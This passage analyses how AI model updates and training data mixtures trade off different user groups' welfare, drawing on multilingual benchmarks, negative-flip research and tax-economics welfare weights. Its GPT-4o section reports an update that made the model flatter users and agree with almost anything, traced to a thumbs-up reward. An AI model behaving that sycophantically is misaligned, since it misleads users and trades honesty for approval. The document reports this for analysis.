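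| Language | Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Fell after an update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 96.9% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 98.1% | No |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 96.0% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.3% | 97.8% | No |
| Italian | 95.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 97.7% | No |
| French | 96.2% | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 97.9% | No |

None of the four languages fell relative to English in either model line. French dropped from second to last among the four in the Sonnet line, but only because the others gained more. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points, such as the gains in Spanish, Italian and French between the two Opus models, are too small to mean much.

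A language's score relative to English can rise even when accuracy falls in both languages. If English accuracy fell from 90% to 88% and Spanish accuracy from 87% to 86%, the Spanish score would rise from 96.7% to 97.7%. The later table fixes English at 100% for every model, so it can't show whether this happened. These four languages also have plenty of text, so their scores don't show how an update affects Swahili. The scores don't count flips either, and a language's average can rise while many correct answers become wrong. The newest edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, which covers Claude Opus 5.5 and its siblings, uses scores from Global-MMLU, a different test that spans 42 languages, so they can't be compared with the old ones.

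### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI took back

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything. On 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In a longer post in May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its pre-release tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

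This is a case of scalarization, in which one objective gains weight and another loses it. Suppose flattery lowers the main reward by 1 and raises the thumbs reward by 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, so training encourages it. A moderate change in the weights can therefore reverse how a model behaves toward all its users. The thumbs reward also counts only the people who press the buttons, and people who press them more often have more influence on it.

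OpenAI published no breakdown of who liked the update. Some users presumably did, and they lost a manner they preferred when the company restored the old version. People who benefited from the update's other changes lost those too. The episode is good evidence that reward weights affect the behavior every user gets, but poor evidence about capacity, because the trouble came from what the training rewarded. OpenAI's account gives no reason to think the model had too few parameters to be both friendly and honest.

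### The withdrawal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users objected, often because they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. The company also made GPT-5 warmer and later added tone presets. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and said that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use.

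Even 0.1% can be a lot of people, such as 100,000 out of 100 million daily users or 500,000 out of 500 million. The share also depends on which users are counted. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o after its return, so if 5% of all users paid, the same people would make up 2% of those who had the choice. GPT-4o was also no longer the default, and some people who preferred it may never have looked for it in the menu.

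A usage share, like a preference comparison, doesn't measure how much the outcome matters to each person. A count taken in January would also miss people who left ChatGPT the previous August. The first withdrawal may therefore have caused some of the low usage, much as a badly served group shrinks in Hashimoto and colleagues' model of user retention.

GPT-4o's replacement by GPT-5 is weak evidence that users who preferred different versions were competing for capacity inside a network. The models also differed in their data, training and probably cost per answer, and OpenAI has not published the size of either. The later presets suggest that one model can, at least in part, offer several tones, so the original loss of warmth may have come from the choice of default tone rather than a lack of capacity.

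The users did compete for the machines and staff that the developer divides among its models. A model with few users costs more per user to run, because its parameters occupy memory on the machines even when few requests arrive. Unlike the division of parameters during training, this decision was deliberate, and the company gave a number to justify it.

### Keeping what the old version did well

Developers can limit negative flips while they train the new version. Yan and colleagues first tried giving extra weight to training examples that the old version got right. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this lowered the negative flip rate only from 6.4% to 5.7%. On a collection of wildlife photographs, it raised the rate from 7.8% to 11.1% and made the new version less accurate.

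Their alternative, focal distillation, penalizes the new version when its output moves away from the old version's, with a larger penalty on examples the old version got right. Focal distillation cut the flip rate on ImageNet to 2.4%, with almost the same accuracy. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained networks lowered the rate further, to 1.7%, but required about 16 times as many parameters.

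Distillation of this kind protects the users whom the old version served well. A group that the old version served badly has few correct answers to protect, so the penalty does little for it and may slow the changes that would help it.

Developers can also blend the versions after training. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, propose

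final parameters = α × old parameters + (1 − α) × new parameters

where α lies between 0 and 1. They tested it on small text classifiers, including one that sorts banking customers' questions into 77 types. The update added more training examples.

| Version | Accuracy | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 82.8% | none |
| New, retrained from the pretrained model | 86.2% | 3.0% |
| New, trained further from the old version | 86.3% | 1.6% |
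| Blend of the old version and the one trained further | 85.5% | 0.8% |

Starting from the old version matters because it keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. On another dataset, the fully retrained version was about three times as far from the old version, and blends of the two had high losses. A blend takes no extra computation to run, and the developer can adjust α without retraining, for instance after users complain. But when the update added a whole new category of news articles, blending gave about as many flips as retraining. Schumann and colleagues report overall accuracy, so a blend that keeps the average could still lose part of what the new version had learned for a small group, as can happen when developers merge models by averaging.

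In another approach, from Cai and colleagues, the new version generates several outputs and the old version picks one. This reduced flips more than distillation or averaging outputs did, and it sometimes raised accuracy, but it requires running a second model.

Sheng and Lu instead used a risk signal to send the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, two Google models, this repaired 29% of the flips on a programming test and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, routing by the same kind of signal repaired 27% of the flips on school mathematics but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because some of the old version's answers replaced correct new ones. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

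The simplest remedy is to let users keep the old version, as OpenAI did for some of them between August 2025 and February 2026. The developer doesn't have to predict which cases will break. Unlike flip counts, this remedy also works for disagreements over taste. It helps only people who notice the change, have access to the old version and know how to select it, and only while the developer keeps that version running. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page already labels Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 as deprecated.

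## Argument: whether dividing capacity counts as weighing users' welfare

OpenAI gave a number to justify retiring GPT-4o, so anyone could dispute the decision. Developers rarely justify how a network divides its capacity among users, because nobody decides this directly. But someone with access to the model could still calculate how much weight each group of users would have to be given to produce the same division. The argument that training weighs users' welfare depends on that calculation.

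### Calculating the weights

Suppose a trained model serves groups A and B, and the developer trains it slightly further on A's data. A's loss falls by 0.01 and B's rises by 0.03. If the original model minimized a weighted sum of the two losses, a change this small must leave the sum where it was. Otherwise the change or its reverse would have lowered the sum, and the model would not have been at the minimum. So

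weight of A × 0.01 = weight of B × 0.03

and A counts three times as much as B. In a model trained to the minimum of the average loss, this ratio equals the ratio of the groups' data shares. But the calculation works without knowing the data mixture, since it needs only the model and some text from each group. With ten groups, nine different trades of this kind are enough to fix all the ratios.

The factor of three is a weight on group A as a whole, so how much each user counts depends on the sizes of the groups. If A has three times as many users as B, all users count equally, but if the groups are the same size, each user in A counts as much as three users in B.

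The strongest case for calling this a weighing of welfare compares the developer with a planner who measures welfare by loss and decides that A should count three times as much as B. That planner would choose the same model. Most people would call the planner's decision a judgment about whose welfare matters more, and it is hard to see why the same outcome would be neutral when a data mixture produces it. The argument depends on a real conflict between the groups, which limited capacity can create. Rosenfeld and Xu observe that research on aligning language models has largely overlooked the complications of limited capacity.

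### Classifiers as planners

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove a version of this for classifiers that decide who gets something desirable, such as a loan. For any set of decisions that minimizes a loss, some welfare weights would lead a planner to choose the same allocation. The planner divides a fixed budget of the good to maximize the welfare-weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Hu and Chen assume that everyone has the same utility function and that more of the good always helps, but each extra unit helps less than the one before.

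The proof works backwards from the allocation. Let m_i be the utility that person i would gain from a little more of the good. If the planner can't improve the weighted sum by moving a little from one person to another, then weight times gain must be the same number, k, for everybody:

w_i = k / m_i

If three people would gain 4, 2 and 1 from a little more capacity, the current division implies weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The person who would gain least has the largest weight, because only a planner who valued that person highly would already have given them so much.

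*Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (Hu and Chen, 2018) applies this to loans and income. Suppose two applicants get the same score, but a loan would add half as much to the richer one's utility. Treating them alike implies giving the richer applicant twice the welfare weight. When the decision is yes or no, the weights aren't unique, because any weights that rank applicants' weighted gains in the same order as their scores lead to the same loans.

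The correspondence between the classifier and the planner is weaker than it sounds. The proof doesn't use the fact that the classifier minimized a loss, so the same steps would find weights for a division made by lottery. Some weights always fit because the planner can split the good in any way, so no division of the whole budget is wasteful. In a neural network, the parameters limit which outcomes are possible, and training can stop at a wasteful outcome that no positive weights fit. If positive weights do fit a network, we have learned something about it that doesn't follow from the proof.

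### The precedent in tax economics

Economists already do this calculation for governments. In the usual theory of taxation, they start with a view about whose welfare counts and work out the best taxes. In *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, Bourguignon and Spadaro (2005) start with the taxes and work out which welfare weights would make those taxes the best. Bergstrom and Dodds describe growing interest in this "inverse taxation problem".

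The simplest method comes from Isaak and Jessen (2023), in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*. At the optimum, the cost of giving a group one euro must equal the group's weighted benefit. They therefore calculate what it would cost to give people at each income percentile 100 euros, including the effect on tax revenue when those people change how much they work. If a euro for low earners cost the government 1.20 euros and a euro for high earners cost 0.60, low earners would count twice as much. A developer who trains a model slightly further on one group's data makes the same kind of small transfer.

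Bourguignon and Spadaro applied their version to France. Where top earning power follows a Pareto distribution, a standard shape for high incomes, their formula for the average weight on people above a given level reduces to

average weight = 1 − t / (1 − t) × a / (1 + 1/ε)

Here t is the tax on the next euro earned, a measures how quickly the distribution thins out toward the top, and ε is the elasticity of labour supply, or how strongly people change how much they work when their take-home pay changes. The average weight across the population is 1. The highest tax rate in the sample, counting health insurance contributions as taxes, was 57%. With a = 2.5, that rate gives a weight of 0.70 if ε is 0.1 and −0.10 if ε is 0.5.

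So, depending on ε, the same taxes can imply that the government values top earners somewhat less than average, or that it would count making them poorer as a gain. In the French data, with ε at 0.5, the average weight on single workers turned negative above about the 92nd percentile. Bourguignon and Spadaro offer three explanations. The government may underestimate how people respond to taxes, it may put a negative value on the welfare of the rich, or it may not be maximizing any of the usual welfare functions, in which case some reform could make everyone better off. They consider the last two more likely, and add that tax schedules may reflect political forces more than any well-defined social objective.

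Other results also raise doubt about whether the welfare weights implied by a policy reflect anyone's values. In *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, Bastani and Lundberg (2017) found that Swedish taxes from 1971 to 2012 implied high weights on people without work, small weights on low earners, and a local peak around the median. Few people would defend that pattern as a theory of justice. Hendren (2020) uses such weights to measure what it costs the government to provide a dollar at each income level, without attributing them to anyone's values. The weights are closer to values when somebody has deliberately proposed the policy, as in Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), who calculated them from Dutch parties' election proposals.

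The calculation is better justified for a network than for a tax system. A developer can measure the trade-off between groups by training further, whereas tax economists have to estimate how people would respond. Ordinary training also minimizes a weighted sum, and we can't assume that a parliament does. But a network's trade-offs are in units of loss, while tax economists work with money.

### From loss to welfare

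A drop of 0.01 in loss may mean a slightly better turn of phrase for one user and a correct dosage for another. To convert a group's weight on loss into a weight on welfare, we divide it by the welfare the group gains per unit drop in loss, which is Hu and Chen's formula again. If A has three times B's weight in the loss, and the same drop in loss does B's users twice as much good as A's, then A's welfare weight is six times B's. If it does B's users half as much good, A's welfare weight is 1.5 times B's.

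Nobody knows these conversion rates, and Rosenfeld and Xu list the need to compare utility between people among the standing criticisms of welfare economics. But this difficulty affects every policy that helps some people at others' expense, and a rough range can be enough. If we are confident that the rate lies between 0.5 and 2, A is favoured across that whole range.

Comparing versions of a model over time doesn't require knowing the conversion rates, as long as they have stayed about the same. If the trade-off implies a ratio of 3 in one version and 6 in the next, A's relative weight has roughly doubled. Bourguignon and Spadaro similarly recommend comparing the implied weights before and after a tax reform to see which way it shifts them.

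### Models that waste capacity

If further training on A's data lowers both groups' losses, no positive weights fit the model. If each loss falls by 0.01, for example, the formula gives one group a negative weight, as with the French top earners. The negative weight is better interpreted as a sign of waste than of hostility toward that group. UniMax's gains over the standard language mixture suggest that real models are often in this position to some degree.

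The model doesn't have to be exactly on the Pareto front for the welfare weights to be useful. If a developer can find updates that help both groups by 0.001 and others that move 0.03 from one group to the other, the waste is small compared with the trade-off, and the ratio of one group's gain to the other's loss gives roughly the right weights. That local ratio can still mislead in the narrow linear networks that Hu, Xian and colleagues analysed. A balanced model may have a well-defined trade-off with nearby models, but a planner using the weights implied by that trade-off would prefer a distant and much less balanced model.

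The weight a finished model gives each group may also differ from the weight the developer set. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) compares classifiers trained on a weighted objective with classifiers trained without weights, whose predictions the researchers then corrected to suit the same objective. The corrected classifiers did better even on the weighted objective, which the paper attributes to weights distorting what a classifier gains from learning. Without the correction, unweighted training did worse than weighted training. So a developer who wants to know how much a group counts should measure the trade-offs in the trained model as well as read the training settings.

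### Weights that change with the topic

In preference training, a group's influence depends on who rated which prompts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives this for a model in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, and users send the same mix of requests that raters saw. Under these assumptions, training on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that, for each request, picks one of the people who rated that kind of request and follows that person's choice.

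A person's weight in this lottery is their chance of getting their way, whereas a welfare weight multiplies their gains. Like Borda count, the lottery takes little account of how strongly people feel, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the utilitarian best. In their four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the lottery lost only a limited fraction. Still, where users disagree and the model can't tell them apart, training is closer to giving people a share of the votes than to weighing their welfare.

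The lottery also gives one person different weights on different topics. We could accept this and say that the weights form a schedule, as tax weights do across incomes. But there is a problem with reading such a schedule as a judgment about people. Suppose A counts three times as much as B on medical questions, and B counts three times as much as A on cooking. The developer could then shift both topics slightly:

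| Change | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, toward B | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Cooking, toward A | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Both together | −0.02 | −0.02 |

If the groups ask both kinds of question equally often and care about them equally, both groups would be better off. A planner with a settled view of how much A and B matter would have made these changes already. Weighting the groups differently by topic makes sense only if the stakes also differ by topic, for example because A's users depend on the medical answers and B's don't.

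### Groups that gain from sharing

A group that is served better by a shared model than by one of its own seems to have no grounds for complaint. Suppose a model trained only on Swahili has a loss of 3.4 on Swahili text, and the shared model has a loss of 3.0 on the same text. Swahili writers gain from sharing, so it may seem odd to say that training trades their welfare against anyone else's.

But the shared model could divide its capacity in many ways, and several of them might beat 3.4. If a little more Swahili training would lower the Swahili loss by 0.05 and raise the English loss by 0.01, the Swahili group has a fifth of the English group's weight in that choice. Both groups can do better than they would alone and still disagree about how to divide the capacity. Developers can measure separately whether a group is worse off than it would be alone and how much weight it has in the shared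 model.

The objection succeeds when one setting of the parameters gives every group its lowest possible loss. Any positive weights then fit, so the model implies none in particular. When no such setting exists, the ratio of the weights still doesn't measure how much a group stands to lose. In the 200-language experiment, for example, extra experts removed most of the interference, so a group could then have a low weight in the remaining trade-off without losing much.

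### Description, responsibility and injustice

The argument so far supports the descriptive claim that training behaves as if it weighted each group's welfare. This claim holds only if the groups compete at the margin, the model wastes little capacity, and loss tracks welfare at least roughly. It doesn't require that anyone intended the weights. The best support comes from small multilingual models, where changing the training mixture improved quality in some languages and worsened it in others. Outsiders can't measure this trade-off in a closed assistant because they can't train it further.

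The fact that nobody chose the weights is an objection to holding developers responsible for them, not to the claim that dividing capacity weighs users' welfare. Responsibility usually depends on whether a person could have foreseen an outcome and avoided it with reasonable effort. Developers don't decide how much Swahili text exists, but they do decide how often training uses it, how large the network is and whose ratings count. They can also test data mixtures on small networks with little compute. But retraining the same design from a different random start breaks a few percent of cases, and nobody can foresee which users will be affected.

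Citizens hold parliaments responsible for compromise taxes that no single member wanted, so a developer's lack of a plan isn't a complete excuse. Once a developer knows about the trade-off, leaving the mixture unchanged is also a decision. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting weights openly concentrates power in whoever sets them. They reply that pooled training already fixes the weights through the choice of raters, and that stating the weights lets people contest them, but they leave open who should set them. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) makes a similar case for public programmes, and audits an observed allocation by estimating the welfare function consistent with it.

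To call the weights unjust, we need a view about how benefits should be distributed as well as a comparison of the groups' results. Hu and Chen proved that tightening a limit on how differently a classifier may treat two groups can leave both groups with fewer favourable decisions. So a developer could equalize losses across languages by making the model worse in every language, and a remaining gap doesn't prove that anyone has been wronged.

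### Three ways to divide the same capacity

Suppose a model has 100 units of capacity to divide between equal numbers of English and Swahili writers, and that we can measure their welfare on one scale. Capacity has diminishing returns, and it does more for English writers because there is more English text to learn from:

English writer's welfare = 2 × √(English capacity)

Swahili writer's welfare = √(Swahili capacity)

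A utilitarian maximizes the sum of the two groups' welfare. A worst-off-first view, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, maximizes the lower of the two. The bargaining view, after John Nash, maximizes the product of the groups' gains over what each would have without an agreement. Here, each would have zero. The table also includes a utilitarian who guarantees everyone at least 6 points, and ordinary training when English supplies 80% of the data and loss is the negative of welfare.

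| Rule | Capacity (English, Swahili) | Welfare (English, Swahili) | Sum | Implied weight of a Swahili writer, with English at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 80, 20 | 17.9, 4.5 | 22.4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian with a floor of 6 | 64, 36 | 16.0, 6.0 | 22.0 | 1.5 |
| Bargaining | 50, 50 | 14.1, 7.1 | 21.2 | 2 |
| Worst-off first | 20, 80 | 8.9, 8.9 | 17.9 | 4 |
| Ordinary training, 80% English data | 98.5, 1.5 | 19.8, 1.2 | 21.1 | 0.25 |

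The last column comes from the trade-off at the bargaining solution. If one unit of capacity moves to Swahili there, an English writer loses about 0.14 points and a Swahili writer gains about 0.07, so the Swahili writer must count twice as much as the English writer.

Each view is open to an objection. Utilitarianism gives Swahili writers less capacity because they are harder to help. The worst-off-first rule moves capacity to them until the last unit gives a Swahili writer only a quarter of what it takes from an English writer. Bargaining gives more of the shared model to the group with better alternatives. If English writers could fall back on their own model, worth 12 points, the agreement would give English 76 units instead of 50.

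A welfare floor is a compromise, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it always amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. They also tested floors using 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot answers. Without floors, some people did worse than if the model had picked answers at random. Floors removed that harm but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. The loss came from a small number of people who could be protected only by substantially reducing the welfare of the rest.

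An observer who sees only the 50/50 split can't tell whether the developer favours bargaining with equal weights or is a utilitarian who counts Swahili writers double. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, separate the two by studying many decisions. They use a single formula,

welfare = (w₁ × u₁^p + w₂ × u₂^p + …)^(1/p)

where u is each person's utility and w each person's weight. It gives the utilitarian view at p = 1, approaches bargaining as p nears 0, and approaches worst-off first as p becomes very negative. They prove that past decisions can reveal p and the weights together, but that the number of decisions needed grows somewhat faster than the number of people whose weights are unknown. A developer with a few model versions and hundreds of user groups would leave far too short a record.

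Some conclusions don't depend on p. In the table, ordinary training gives each Swahili writer a quarter of an English writer's weight, while the utilitarian, bargaining and worst-off-first views all give Swahili writers at least equal weight. Total welfare under ordinary training is even lower than under the bargaining solution. Defending ordinary training would require another reason, such as that English writers pay more or supplied the data. The utilitarian objection does depend on the welfare scale, and would disappear if the scale understated English writers' welfare by a factor of four. Swahili writers would still be much worse off, though, and the other two objections would remain.
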